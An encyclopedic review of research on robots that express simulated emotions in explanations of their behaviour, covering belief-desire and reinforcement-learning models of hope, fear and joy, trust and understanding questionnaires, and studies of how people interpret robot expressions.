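# Emotional Expression in Robots' Explanations and Its Effect on Human Trust and Understanding

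## What it means for a robot to explain itself with emotion

In human-robot interaction, a *self-explanation* is an account that a robot or software agent gives of why it did, or is about to do, something. It can be speech, text on a screen or a nonverbal signal. Most self-explanations that researchers have built so far consist of facts and goals. A smaller body of work adds emotion, through a word such as "fear", a worried face, a tone of voice or a gesture, in the hope that people will understand the robot better and trust it when they should. Designers either script the emotional expression in advance or have the software compute it from the robot's own data, and neither method requires the robot to have feelings.

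### One request, five explanations

Suppose a rescue robot is searching a damaged building with a human partner. It reaches a room with an injured man inside, detects rubble across the doorway, and calls the partner over. She is busy two rooms away and wants to know why she should come. The robot's designers could word its answer in at least five ways.

| Kind of explanation | What the partner hears or sees | What she learns about why the robot called |
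|---|---|---|
| Belief | "Come here, because this rubble is too heavy for me to lift alone." | What the obstacle is, and why the robot cannot continue without her |
| Goal | "Come here, because I want to get the man in this room out." | What the help is for |
| Emotion as reason | "Come here, because I fear he cannot wait." | The man may be running out of time, and this counted in the robot's choice |
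| Emotion as tag | "Come here, because this rubble is too heavy for me to lift alone. I am concerned!" | The same as from the belief alone |
| Emotional signal | "Come here," with a worried face on the robot's screen | Something is wrong, but she cannot tell what |

The partner can predict from the belief that the robot would have cleared a lighter pile by itself, and she knows to bring a lever. She learns less from the goal, because she could have guessed it on a rescue mission. *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition in the Usefulness of Robot Explanations* (Kopecka, Such and Luck, 2024) cites the psychologist Bertram Malle for the general point that people in familiar settings tend to have similar goals, so an observer can often infer the goal from the action, while beliefs are harder to infer.

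An *emotion as reason* is an emotion that the robot cites as part of why it acts. Here it adds that the man's condition may not allow a delay, which neither the belief nor the goal conveys. The partner can now infer that this room comes before the others, and that the robot would probably not have cited fear for someone with a sprained ankle. But most of the new information comes from the words "he cannot wait", and she would still learn it if the robot said "think" instead of "fear". The word "fear" adds only that the robot's software ranks the delay as a bad outcome, and as a possible one rather than a certain one. So if people in an experiment understand the robot better after the fear sentence than after a bare request for help, the emotion may have had little to do with it. A fair comparison keeps the facts constant and changes only the emotion word.

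An *emotion as tag* is an emotion that designers add to an explanation that is complete without it. If "I am concerned!" were deleted, the partner could give exactly the same account of why the robot called. The tag might still make her hurry, warm to the robot, or find it irritating, but none of these reactions would require her to know more about the robot's reasons.

The worried face is harder to classify. It is an *emotional signal*, meaning a face, sound, movement or light that shows a state of the robot without words. A partner who sees the same worried face at every doorway learns nothing from it. If the face appears only when the software estimates that a victim is in danger, she can learn over a shift to recognize it as a sign of danger, even though the face alone doesn't identify what the danger is. The tag also conveys some information if the robot includes it on some occasions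 and omits it on others. Unlike a phrase that a designer scripts into every message, a *state-based* emotion can vary in this way because software computes it from the robot's beliefs, goals or learning signal.

### Why researchers turned to emotion

The case for emotion in robots' explanations starts from how people explain each other's actions, which Kaptein (2020) reviews in *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, a doctoral thesis from Delft. When people think an action is deliberate, they explain it by the mental states they suppose are behind it, a practice known as folk psychology. These are often beliefs and desires. For example, a man takes a few days off because he thinks no deadline is near and wants to rest. But some explanations sound incomplete without an emotion. The philosopher Sabine Döring separates expressive actions from rational ones. Kicking a chair at home after a bad day at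 work is an expressive action. It achieves nothing, and "I was angry" is almost the only explanation for it. An action with a purpose can also need an emotion to explain it, as when someone hurries across a street because they are afraid of a dangerous-looking man who was staring.

Robots rarely do anything like kicking the chair, so Döring's second case is the one that applies to them. It is also the weaker case, since a belief ("that man looked dangerous") could explain much of what the emotion explains.

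Theorists disagree about what sort of explanation an emotion gives. The philosopher Paul Churchland groups emotions with hunger and pain, as states that support simple causal explanations such as "I was trembling because I was scared." Malle treats some emotions as reasons. Alongside beliefs and desires, he recognises *valuings*, such as liking, enjoying or fearing something, which express a positive or negative stance toward an action or its outcome. Valuings differ from beliefs because they cannot be false, and from desires because they can concern something a person already has, such as a roof overhead. If a robot says "I fear he cannot wait", its statement has the form of a proper reason on Malle's view, but on Churchland's it looks more like a report of the state that caused the robot's behaviour.

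Explainable agents mostly cite only beliefs and goals in their explanations, largely because of how programmers build them. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that stores its current information about the world (beliefs), the outcomes it is meant to bring about (desires, or goals) and the course of action it has committed to (intentions). It selects actions by checking which plans fit its goals and current beliefs. Since all of these are explicit data, the program can answer a "why" question by looking up the entries that led to the action.

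*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) illustrates the procedure with an agent that fetches coffee. The agent can get it from the staff kitchen, which requires a card; from the office of a colleague, Ann, if she is in; or from a shop, which costs money. If it gets its own card and goes to the kitchen, a full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts: one goal (kitchen coffee), three beliefs (it has a card of its own, a staff card is available, Ann is out) and two preferences (its own card over a colleague's, kitchen coffee over shop coffee). The question of why it took its own card *instead of a colleague's* has a shorter, "contrastive" answer with only two of these parts, the belief that it has a card and the preference for using it.

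Those preferences are Winikoff's version of Malle's valuings. BDI agents of this kind therefore already represent something a little like emotion, although in the coffee example it is only a ranking, without fear or relief. *The role of emotion in self-explanations by cognitive agents* (2017) goes further and proposes simulating emotions in the agent. The paper describes three uses for them: the agent could explain the emotions themselves, put emotion words into its explanations, or use an emotion as a rule of thumb for choosing which beliefs and desires to mention. In the third case, an agent might use simulated fear only to pick two items out of six, and its explanation might contain no emotion words.

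There is also a gap in research on how robots deliver explanations. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021) surveyed the field and found work on the content of robots' answers but almost none on tone, approach or style of interaction. An emotion given as a reason is part of the content, while tags and faces are mostly part of the delivery. A robot could get the content right and the delivery wrong, or the reverse.

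People may not want robots to explain themselves the way people do. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) examined the explanations that people expected robots to give. The human-like ones mostly concerned perception, desire and thinking, and very few cited the robot's feelings. The paper cites earlier findings that people find it eerie when machines express emotions, and that they believe robots can think and act much more readily than they believe robots can feel.

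### What "helps" could mean

Whether emotion helps depends on the outcome, and studies measure at least six that are easy to confuse: liking, anthropomorphism, trust, calibrated trust, perceived understanding and tested understanding. Wang (2024), who added emotion to an agent's explanations in a teamwork task, measured trust, anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability and team performance separately. Not all studies separate outcomes this carefully, and the questionnaires themselves don't fully distinguish some of them.

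*Anthropomorphism* is seeing human qualities, such as feelings, in a thing that is not human, and *animacy* is how alive the thing seems. Researchers usually measure both, along with liking, using the Godspeed questionnaires, which Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009) adapted from earlier scales in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety of robots*. Respondents rate the robot on five-point scales between pairs of opposite words, such as "machinelike/humanlike" for anthropomorphism, "dead/alive" for animacy and "unfriendly/friendly" for liking.

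Early results suggested that the anthropomorphism items consistently measure one thing. Their Cronbach's alpha, a statistic for this consistency, was between 0.86 and 0.93, where 0.7 is the customary minimum. Alpha for the animacy items only just reached 0.70. But the pair "artificial/lifelike" appears in both sets, so the two scores necessarily overlap. The HRI Scale Database's entry *Godspeed scale* (2024) gives the instrument 23% on a checklist of good practice in scale design, in part because its developers ran no factor analysis, the standard check on whether items fall into the groups the designer intended.

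*Trust* is willingness to rely on the robot when something is at stake. Researchers can observe it, for instance by recording whether the partner drops what she is doing and comes, or they can use a questionnaire. The trust scale in *Features of Explainability* (2022) is typical. Its eight statements include "I am confident in the app. I feel that it works well" and "I like using the system for decision making", though the latter seems close to a measure of liking.

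Respondents to the Trust Perception Scale-HRI, from 2016, estimate what percentage of the time a robot will be, for example, dependable. The full 40-item form includes "friendly", "pleasant", "conscious" and "lifelike". A smiling robot could get a higher trust score from those four items alone, without anyone becoming more willing to rely on it. The short form omits them, so it is safer for studies of emotion. According to the database's entry *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024), the paper that introduced the scale does not define trust.

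*MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, 2019), a 16-item measure, distinguishes capacity trust, which people have in an agent that seems reliable or capable, from moral trust, which they have in one that seems ethical or sincere. The distinction suits emotional robots because a worried voice might well make a robot seem more sincere without changing people's opinion of its skill at finding victims.

*Calibrated trust* is trust that is high when the robot is right and low when it is wrong. An average trust score cannot show this, so an experiment has to include trials in which the robot errs and test whether people rely on it less in those trials. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) includes an item on whether an explanation lets the user judge when to "trust and not trust" the system, but the item only measures people's opinion of their own judgement.

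Understanding has the same two sides. *Perceived understanding* is how well people say they understand the robot, which the first item of the satisfaction scale measures. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more thorough measure of it, TOROS, developed with 1,223 participants. Its 26 items cover how illegible, explainable and predictable a robot's behaviour seems. Angelopoulos and colleagues separate what TOROS measures from trust because a person can follow what a machine is doing and still judge it unreliable. They also warn that transparency can lead to overtrust.

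*Tested understanding* is how well people predict or correctly describe what the robot does and why. To test the rescue partner, an experimenter might describe the next doorway, ask her to predict whether the robot will call, and check her answer against the program. Such tests take more effort than a rating, and many studies of explanation don't include them. Kaptein asked 19 children and 19 adults which of two explanations better helped them understand a robot's action, and found that adults preferred explanations that gave goals more than children did. Kopecka and colleagues asked 468 people to rate the usefulness of four kinds of explanation for a household robot's actions, and the explanation that gave both the belief and the goal was rated highest. Both studies measured preference, and someone can prefer an explanation but still predict the robot's actions badly.

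Questionnaires are still useful because, as Saad, Roesler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The human-robot interaction scale database*, task times and performance scores do not capture what a person perceives or feels. Bartneck and colleagues nevertheless consider observed behaviour more reliable where it is available, partly because people answering a questionnaire afterwards may give the answer that seems socially acceptable.

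Winikoff's own experiment shows that, even with no emotion involved, changing the type of explanation can raise trust without consistently raising perceived understanding. He analysed answers from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with full explanations, contrastive ones or none. Compared with full explanations, contrastive ones raised trust in both machines (for the pancake robot, a median of 3.5 against 3.0 on a five-point scale). They raised perceived understanding in only one of six scenarios, and the perceived quality of the explanation in none. Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who read no explanation.

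If a plain explanation does not reliably work better than no explanation, an emotional explanation that works better than a plain one may still not work better than none. Testing this requires a group that receives no explanation.

### Two routes to trust

Emotion could affect any of these outcomes, either by giving people information about the robot or by changing how they respond to it socially. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) reproduces the scheme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, used to evaluate explainable AI. In that scheme, explanations should improve the user's mental model of the system and how well the two perform together, which should lead to appropriate trust. Emotion would fit this scheme if it helped the user predict the robot's behavior by revealing something about its state. An emotional robot may also seem more human, likeable or sincere, and people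 may rely on it more for that reason, however well they understand how it works.

Emotion can produce the same high trust score whether it works by conveying information or by making the robot endearing, as long as the robot is right. The partner's behavior will differ when the robot is wrong, for example when it mistakes a coat on the floor for an injured man. If the robot's worry weakens when its sensor readings are doubtful, a partner who has learned to read the signal will hesitate, whereas a partner who trusts the robot because it is endearing will rush to help. Even informative emotion has a limit, because a state-based emotion reflects the robot's estimate of the world, including its mistakes. If the software assigns high confidence to the coat being a man, the robot will show real alarm, in the sense that the alarm matches its data, and the partner will not be able to tell from its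 face that the data are wrong.

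## How an emotion could carry information about a robot's reasons

A state-based emotion needs a rule for when it appears and how strong it is. Researchers have worked out two kinds of rule in detail. One computes emotions from explicit beliefs and desires, and suits robots that plan. The other computes them from the error signal that drives trial-and-error learning, and suits robots that are still learning a task. Both are more developed as theory than as working explanation systems, which is normal for the field. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, reviewed 105 publications on systems that explain themselves and found that most of the approaches were still conceptual and that there was no accepted standard for evaluating them.

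### What a simulated emotion could do for an explanation

*The role of emotion in self-explanations by cognitive agents* proposes three uses of emotion: explaining the emotion, wording the reasons, and choosing which reasons to mention. All three are based on *cognitive appraisal*, the psychological theory that emotions come from evaluating events against what one wants. If a program produces fear by checking a belief against a desire, the fear can be traced to that belief and that desire.

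Simulated emotions could help a robot choose which reasons to mention. A robot in the middle of a mission may hold hundreds of beliefs and dozens of goals, many of which bear on its last action. Kaptein met a smaller version of this problem in a health app for children with diabetes. A video that the app suggested could serve far too many learning goals to list, so the app picked one at random and gave that as its reason. A less arbitrary rule would be to find the robot's strongest simulated emotion and mention the belief and desire that produced it.

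The argument about wording is weaker. People cite emotions when they explain themselves, but *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* found that they seldom expect robots to. Emotional wording doesn't require any simulation, either. Kaptein's app turned a plain explanation into an "affective" one by replacing "I want you to learn" with "It would make me happy if you learn".

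Explaining an emotion matters most once the robot has shown it, because a partner who sees a worried face will want to know what is wrong. A robot that computed its worry can retrieve the inputs to answer, which a robot with a scripted face cannot do. *Self-explanations of a cognitive agent by citing goals and emotions* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2018) describes a proof of concept along these lines with Nao, a small humanoid robot, and an on-screen version of it. The robot played a quiz with its user, chose the questions that would teach the user most, and explained its behaviour by its goals and simulated emotions.

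### Computing hope and fear from two numbers

All of this requires a rule that turns beliefs and desires into emotions, and most psychological theories are too imprecise to program. Computer scientists have most often used the OCC model, named after Ortony, Clore and Collins, which covers more than 20 emotions. To compute them all, a program would need twelve judgements, including how much someone deserves what happens to them, and Kaptein points out that it is unclear how to implement many of these. He builds instead on the psychologist Rainer Reisenzein's belief-desire theory of emotion, which in its minimal form needs two judgements and uses only the beliefs and desires that a BDI agent already has.

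Kaptein has to change the agent in one respect. Ordinary BDI agents can manage with beliefs that are simply true or false, but an agent that learns only afterwards whether it got a job never has a period of uncertainty in which to hope for it. His framework therefore gives each belief a certainty and each desire a strength, both between 0 and 1. Whenever one of these numbers changes, the program computes new emotions about the proposition concerned. Below, c is the old certainty, c′ is the new certainty and u is the strength of the desire.

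Suppose the rescue robot has a desire of strength 0.9 for the injured man to be out of the building before the ceiling gives way. It inspects the ceiling and estimates a 0.4 chance that he will get out in time. While the outcome is open, 0.4 is the new certainty c′. Once the outcome is known, 0.4 becomes the old certainty c, and c′ becomes 1 if he got out in time or 0 if he didn't.

| Emotion | When it arises | Rule | Value | What the robot could say |
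|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hope | Outcome still open | c′u | 0.36 | "I have some hope that we can get him out in time." |
| Fear | Outcome still open | (1 − c′)u | 0.54 | "I'm afraid we won't get him out in time." |
| Happiness | Success | u | 0.9 | "I'm very happy that he is out." |
| Relief | Success | 1 − c | 0.6 | "I'm relieved, because I thought we would probably be too late." |
| Unhappiness | Failure | u | 0.9 | "I'm very unhappy that we were too late." |
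| Disappointment | Failure | c | 0.4 | "I'm disappointed, because I thought we had a fair chance." |

The framework's seventh emotion, surprise, has the same values as relief and disappointment (0.6 on success, 0.4 on failure), but it can arise even if the robot did not want anything.

Hope and fear together contain the same information as the robot's two original numbers, so a partner who knew both could recover those numbers. Hope and fear always add up to u, here 0.36 + 0.54 = 0.9. Dividing hope by u then gives the certainty, 0.36 / 0.9 = 0.4.

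A single emotion is much less informative. A fear of 0.54 also results from a desire of 0.6 and a certainty of 0.1. A robot with those values wants the outcome only moderately and thinks it very unlikely, whereas our rescue robot strongly wants an outcome that it thinks may still happen. The partner would see the same worried face in both cases, although she should probably respond differently to each.

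Oddly, the value of relief depends on how doubtful success was but not on how strongly the robot wanted it, as long as the robot wanted it at all. The robot would be exactly as relieved to recover a glove it barely wanted as to get the man out if it had given both the same odds, and only its happiness would differ.

The rule for fear can make the selection described above. Suppose the robot also wants its battery to last the shift (strength 0.8, certainty 0.95) and its photographs to upload (strength 0.2, certainty 0.5). Its fears about these are 0.04 and 0.10, far below 0.54, so the program would explain its call for help by mentioning the man. But (1 − c′)u is the probability of failure multiplied by how much failure matters, which engineers call expected loss. A program could rank its reasons by expected loss without using the word "fear". The selection argument therefore supports the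 calculation, but calling the result "fear" needs a separate defence.

The same is true of the wording in the children's app. Under the belief-desire rules, happiness on success equals the strength of the desire, so "It would make me happy if you learn this" and "I want you to learn this" express the same value. Because the emotional version is faithful to the model, it gives the child no more information about the robot's reasons than the other version does.

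Kaptein's framework has two further features that make its emotions more lifelike but less informative. The first is decay, which in his example rule weakens an emotion in proportion to the time that has passed. The program recomputes the emotion only when the belief or desire changes. If the robot waits at the doorway while the odds stay at 0.4, its fear falls from 0.54 to 0.27 after half a unit of time, although the man is in as much danger as before. Programmers can set the decay separately for each emotion, so they could slow it or switch it off for fear.

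The other feature is that the face shows only a summary, because a robot may have many emotions at once and a face can't show them all. Kaptein's formula combines all emotions of one kind into a single intensity that is at least as high as the strongest of them. An agent that is happy about a new job (0.7), a new car (0.6) and a dinner out (0.3) gets an overall happiness of 0.76. The program still stores each emotion with the proposition it concerns, so the agent can answer questions about it, but someone who sees only the face can't tell what the agent is happy about.

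Kaptein says the model is inadequate for gratitude and remorse, and that anger might require adding social norms. A robot using the model that dropped something on its partner's foot could compute disappointment but not remorse.

### Joy and distress as prediction errors

Many robots have no list of beliefs and desires to consult. In *reinforcement learning*, a robot tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns a value for each situation. The value V is the total future reward that the robot predicts from there, with later rewards counting for less. After each step, the robot compares its prediction with what it found and computes the *temporal-difference error*:

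r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the robot just received, s is the situation it left, s′ is the situation it reached, and γ is the discount on future reward. Suppose γ is 0.9, there is no immediate reward, and the starting situation is worth 5. If the robot opens a door and reaches a situation worth 8, the error is 0.9 × 8 − 5 = +2.2, which it could express as "That went better than I expected." If it reaches a situation worth 2, the error is 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −3.2, which it could express as "That went a lot worse than I expected." If it moves to another situation worth 5, the error is 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, because it has used a step without getting closer to the reward.

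Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, proposes that all emotions are manifestations of temporal difference errors, with joy a positive error and distress a negative one. He argues this because emotions and these errors both arise when the situation changes in a way that matters to the agent, both are positive or negative, and both change what the agent does next. He calculates the error from the values of actions rather than situations, but notes that this difference doesn't matter for the theory.

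Reward alone would not match emotions as well. Someone who starts with nothing and wins half a million ends up with the same amount of money as someone who loses half of a one-million fortune, but they feel very differently about it.

On this theory, hope and fear are errors that the agent anticipates. The agent needs a model of which situations tend to follow which actions, so it can simulate a step without taking it. If our robot imagines taking the door that leads to a situation worth 2, the imagined error of −3.2 is its fear. The imagined error of +2.2 is its hope. Broekens gives the example of his six-year-old son, who climbed rocks happily, while his wife was frightened just holding the boy near a ravine. The climbing was more dangerous, but she could imagine the fall and he could not. Disappointment and relief come later, when the agent compares what happened with what it anticipated.

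Some support comes from simulation. Broekens and Chetouani (2021), in *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions*, describe a program that learned to walk along a slippery slope beside a cliff. Its simulated fear was higher when the program was closer to the edge, when it simulated more possible futures, and when it chose its imagined actions more randomly. In this way, the simulated fear was a bit like human fear. Broekens says explicitly that such machines simulate emotions and do not feel them.

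The two theories give the same words different meanings, so a partner who learned to read a robot built on one theory would misread a robot built on the other. Suppose a robot is 95% sure of getting something that it wants with a strength of 0.9. Under the belief-desire rules, its hope is about 0.86, close to the maximum. Under Broekens's theory, it has little hope, because a well-trained robot's current value already includes the likely success, and succeeding would barely improve on it. "I'm hopeful" from the planning robot means that it will probably get what it wants, while from the learning robot it means that things may turn out better than its current estimate.

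Broekens and Chetouani want to use these signals to solve a problem in teaching robots. A robot takes many ineffective actions both when it is exploring and when it is following a bad model of the world. An observer cannot tell the two cases apart, but a teacher should correct the robot only in the second.

They illustrate this with an imaginary household robot that wanders around its new owner's bedroom. The owner thinks it is lost, leads it back to the living room and eventually phones the dealer, who explains that it is exploring. She still won't know what to think the next time it wanders. In the second version, the robot looks happy as it wanders, because its designers have made it treat new information as a reward. It shows distress when the owner steers it away, fear when she keeps doing so, and joy when she lets go. When she asks for a drink, the robot predicts a 50% chance of a high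 reward and sets off looking hopeful, and she concludes that it was never lost.

The story makes the signal's purpose clear, but it is fiction, and the owner always draws the right conclusion because the plot requires it. A real owner might think the distress meant that the robot was malfunctioning or disliked her.

### Why a calm robot may be competent or stuck

Learning gradually removes the signal. After each step, the robot moves its old value a fraction of the way towards what it found. If the fraction is a tenth, the error of +2.2 raises the value of the starting situation from 5 to 5.22. The error falls to +1.98 the next time the robot takes the same step, then to +1.78, and to about +0.2 after 22 repetitions. Broekens sees this as support for the theory, since people also get used to good fortune. He writes that an agent that has fully mastered a stable environment has "no salient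 emotions".

A small error may mislead an observer, because it means only that the robot's predictions match its results, and the results may be poor. A robot that has settled on a clumsy route to the kitchen can still predict the outcome well, so it shows no emotion. A robot that starts with all its values at zero and never finds a reward has an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 at every step, so it looks as calm as one that has mastered the task.

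In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) develop a variant of the signal for human teachers. They began with 816 statements from people describing how they thought a simulated robot was learning. Many of these people had mistaken exploration for randomness or concluded that the robot wasn't learning at all. The researchers therefore wanted a signal of how much the robot is learning, whether results are better or worse than predicted. Their "Insight" signal is the average size of the temporal-difference error over the last few steps (five in their tests), ignoring its sign.

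They tested the signal on a simulated cleaning robot in a grid of 64 squares. The robot earned 0.5 for each patch of dirt and 1 for reaching the exit, and lost 1 for breaking a vase. In five runs of 300 attempts, each run with different random numbers, the signal peaked early, before the robot's rewards had visibly improved. It then kept rising and falling, by smaller and smaller amounts, after the behaviour had settled. The signal therefore revealed learning that someone watching only the behaviour would have missed.

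Hilpert and colleagues suggest resolving the ambiguity of a calm robot by looking at the signal and the behaviour together. Once the signal has faded, more teaching is of little use if the robot is doing what the teacher wants, but the robot needs instruction if it is doing something else. This advice is sensible, but the teacher must already know what good behaviour looks like. She can infer from the calm only that the robot is unlikely to improve without help.

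Ignoring the sign of the error also merges joy and distress into one signal, since the +2.2 and −3.2 from the earlier example become 2.2 and 3.2. In the simulation, breaking a vase produced by far the highest average signal, because the robot learned to avoid vases and so never got used to hitting them. Hilpert and colleagues metaphorically call this a "trauma" pattern and suggest that it could help a teacher work out why a robot avoids a particular corner. But they also present Insight as the robot's "Aha!" moment, and a robot that displayed it that way would appear to have its greatest one just after breaking a vase. They have not yet tested how people interpret the signal.

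Designers could choose a signal that doesn't fade. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, surveyed 52 papers and noted that emotions may persist after learning has finished, depending on which part of the learning system they are attached to. One existing approach bases how positive the robot's emotion is on its average reward over time. With that signal, a competent robot would look content and a robot that never found a reward would not. However, average reward is a poor guide to whether the robot is still learning.

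### What an informative emotion requires

An expression of any of these emotions can improve someone's understanding only if it depends on the robot's state, the observer reads it correctly, and plain words or a confidence figure would not convey the same information more easily.

A robot's expression can depend more or less closely on its internal state. Suppose ten of 100 doorways have someone in danger behind them, and the robot looks afraid at eight of those ten and at nine of the other ninety. When the partner sees the frightened face, the chance that someone is in danger is 8 in 17, up from 1 in 10. The expression is therefore useful, although danger is still slightly less likely than not. The decay described earlier can weaken the connection between state and expression, and so can the step from computing an emotion to displaying it. Broekens and Chetouani mention earlier unpublished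 work in which the software rescaled the error before showing it on a simple face, so that the size of the reward didn't affect the expression. This keeps the face from looking extreme, but it also hides how much was at stake. They regard the choice of emotion, its intensity and its timing as open questions. For example, continued distress might be clearer to a teacher if the robot expressed it as frustration.

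To interpret a robot's expression correctly, people must first recognise the emotion, and they can mistake fear for surprise. *EmoACT* (2025) reports that viewers most often took two of the fear animations for the humanoid robot Pepper to be surprise. Broekens and Chetouani argue that people will not confuse the two, because their theory does not count neutral surprise as an emotion and so the robot never expresses it. But people can see surprise even if the robot is not designed to express it. If the partner mistakes fear for surprise half the time and walks on, she will respond at only four of the ten dangerous doorways.

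She must also work out what the emotion is about, and people use context to do this. In *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues found that people responded more negatively to a smile from a competitive partner than to the same smile from a cooperative one. *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* treats this as a calculation in which people combine someone's choices and expressions to infer how much that person cares about others. A rescue partner could similarly combine the robot's frightened face with the cracked ceiling above it. Context makes an expression more useful, but it also means that designers cannot fix the expression's meaning in advance.

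Emotional expression is hardest to justify when the robot could use plain words instead. "Forty percent chance of getting him out in time, top priority" takes a few seconds to say and conveys both the certainty and the importance, whereas the frightened face mixes the two. Emotional signals are more promising where speech is impractical, for example when the user does not share the robot's language, or when a learning robot's state changes at every step, so that it would have to talk constantly. Broekens and Chetouani emphasise that emotional expressions work across languages, and Hilpert and colleagues hope that they will require little mental effort from a teacher.

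But a light that brightens with the size of the error would have the same advantages, so a fair test would compare an emotional display with a neutral display of the same error size.

An emotional display might work less well than a gauge marked "risk", because people may infer more from it than the designers put in. Hilpert and colleagues warn that users could think the robot more sentient or capable than it is, and rely on it too much. Broekens and Chetouani point out that fear in animals goes together with avoiding danger, so someone who sees a frightened robot will probably expect it to act on its fear, but in some designs the emotion has no effect on the robot's choices. A partner who watches the robot grow more afraid as it rolls towards a cracked ceiling may trust it to stop by itself. The gauge would give her less reason to assume that.

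## How people explain robots and read their expressions

Both theories of simulated emotion assume that people think about robots in emotional terms and can recognise the emotions robots express. Researchers have tested these assumptions, mostly by showing people videos or pictures of robots and asking for their interpretations. We can learn from these studies how people already think about robots, but not whether emotion helps anyone understand a robot.

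### 547 explanations of a robot under stress

Kaptein asked 547 people in the United States to explain how a person or a robot had coped with a distressing conversation. He chose coping because emotions trigger it, so if people ever explain a robot's behaviour with emotions, they should do so here. If they don't, they probably won't for an ordinary task such as carrying boxes. This is a sensible way to test whether people give such explanations at all, but it can't show how often they would do so in more ordinary cases.

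Each participant watched a one-minute video, set in health care or a museum, in which a man called Bob upsets Robin. A male actor, a female actor or the robot Pepper played Robin, who responded in one of seven styles from the psychology of coping: confronting Bob, making light of the situation (distancing), holding back (self-control), accepting responsibility, trying to escape the problem (escape-avoidance), working on a solution, or finding something positive in the experience (positive reappraisal). Kaptein animated Pepper to copy an actor's movements as far as the robot's body allowed. The tablet on its chest blocked some gestures, and it gave two or three slow nods where the actor gave five quick ones.

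Participants then typed an answer to the question "Why did Robin respond in that way?" A program called LIWC, which counts words in psychological categories, scored each answer for emotion words.

| Emotion-word score | Explanations of a human | Explanations of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.3% | 27.6% |
| Above 0, up to 8 | 27.6% | 29.7% |
| Above 8, up to 15 | 29.1% | 33.7% |
| Above 15 | 22% | 9% |

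The average score was 9.44 for the human actors and 7.37 for the robot. The difference is small (0.28 standard deviations) and clearest among the most emotional explanations. Kaptein concludes that robots' self-explanations seem to need some emotion, though less than people's do.

The scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear. In the examples that Kaptein prints, the score is the percentage of words that LIWC treats as emotional, regardless of whose emotion it is. "To try and calm the man and retain him as a customer" has one such word in twelve and scores 8.3, above the robot's average, although it only gives Robin's goal. Another participant treated Robin as a machine, writing that it was "programmed to respond this way to customers frustrations when they are lost". That explanation scores 14.3 because the customer's frustration counts too. Among the printed examples, "She was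 frustrated with him for being stubborn" most clearly gives an emotion as Robin's reason.

Another of Kaptein's results suggests that many of the emotion words were about Bob. For some coping styles, the setting mattered more than the actor. When Robin confronted Bob, for example, explanations averaged 10.90 in the museum and 5.95 in the health setting, a gap more than twice as large as the one between humans and the robot. Perhaps Bob seemed more upset in the museum.

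Kaptein also found that when Robin was human, people used more emotion words the more they thought Robin was avoiding the problem or accepting blame, although the coping styles they saw accounted for only 7.4% of the variation in emotion-word use. When Robin was a robot, the coping styles they saw accounted for none of it. Kaptein takes this to mean that people attribute emotions to robots differently than to humans. But we would see the same pattern if most of the emotion words in the robot explanations described someone else's emotions. Someone could check this by rereading the 279 explanations of the robot and noting whose emotions each one mentions.

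### Coping styles that people did and didn't see in the robot

For each coping style, Kaptein also asked participants how well three statements described Robin, which gave the style a score from 0 to 9. He counted a style as recognised if its score was significantly higher than the average for the other six.

By this standard, people recognised confrontation, self-control, acceptance of responsibility and problem-solving in the robot. Kaptein calls distancing borderline, although his appendix reports a strong result for it in the robot (t(37) = 5.3, p < 0.0005). The result for self-control is less impressive because people saw it almost everywhere. The self-controlled robot scored 4.6 for it, and the distancing robot 4.3. People did not reliably recognise positive reappraisal in the robot or in the human actors, which is unsurprising because this style is mostly internal.

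The largest difference was in escape-avoidance, where human actors trying to escape the problem scored 4.6 and the robot scored 1.8. People gave the evasive robot higher scores for self-control (3.3) and problem-solving (2.7). The wording of the questionnaire may explain part of this, since two of the three statements for escape-avoidance describe Robin as wishing or fantasising. People may have noticed the robot dodging Bob but been unwilling to say it wished for anything. Whatever the cause, they judged the evasive behaviour more favourably in the robot than in a human, so a robot can make a good impression with behaviour that people misread.

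### Why people's explanations are a poor template

Kaptein's data wouldn't show that robots should explain themselves with emotion even if every emotion word in it had been about the robot. The participants were describing a video they had just watched, whereas a rescue robot's partner needs to hear about what she hasn't seen.

People also leave useful information out of their explanations. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, only two of the participants' written explanations explicitly mentioned an alternative the robot could have chosen. Yet the same paper cites evidence that mentioning the alternative helps people understand what an autonomous vehicle is doing. People may also include information that doesn't help.

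Kaptein proposes a follow-up study in which the robot would explain itself with sentences his participants wrote, and new participants would rate it for naturalness, appropriateness, warmth, competence and discomfort. These ratings would be a good test of how the explanations come across. To test whether the explanations also inform people, he would need to ask the new participants to predict what the robot does next.

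### What people infer from watching a robot learn

A robot learning a task by trial and error gives observers much less information than Kaptein's robot, which had a conversation partner and a script. In *Can you see how I learn?*, Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025) studied what people infer about an agent's learning from its behaviour alone, without letting them teach it.

In the researchers' first experiment, nine people watched a simulated character learn to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes, and thought aloud about what was going on in its "brain". They made 264 statements, of which 127 fell into four themes: the character's decision making (50), knowledge (36), goals (23) and way of learning (18). A few people mentioned feelings, but too rarely for the researchers to treat feelings as a theme.

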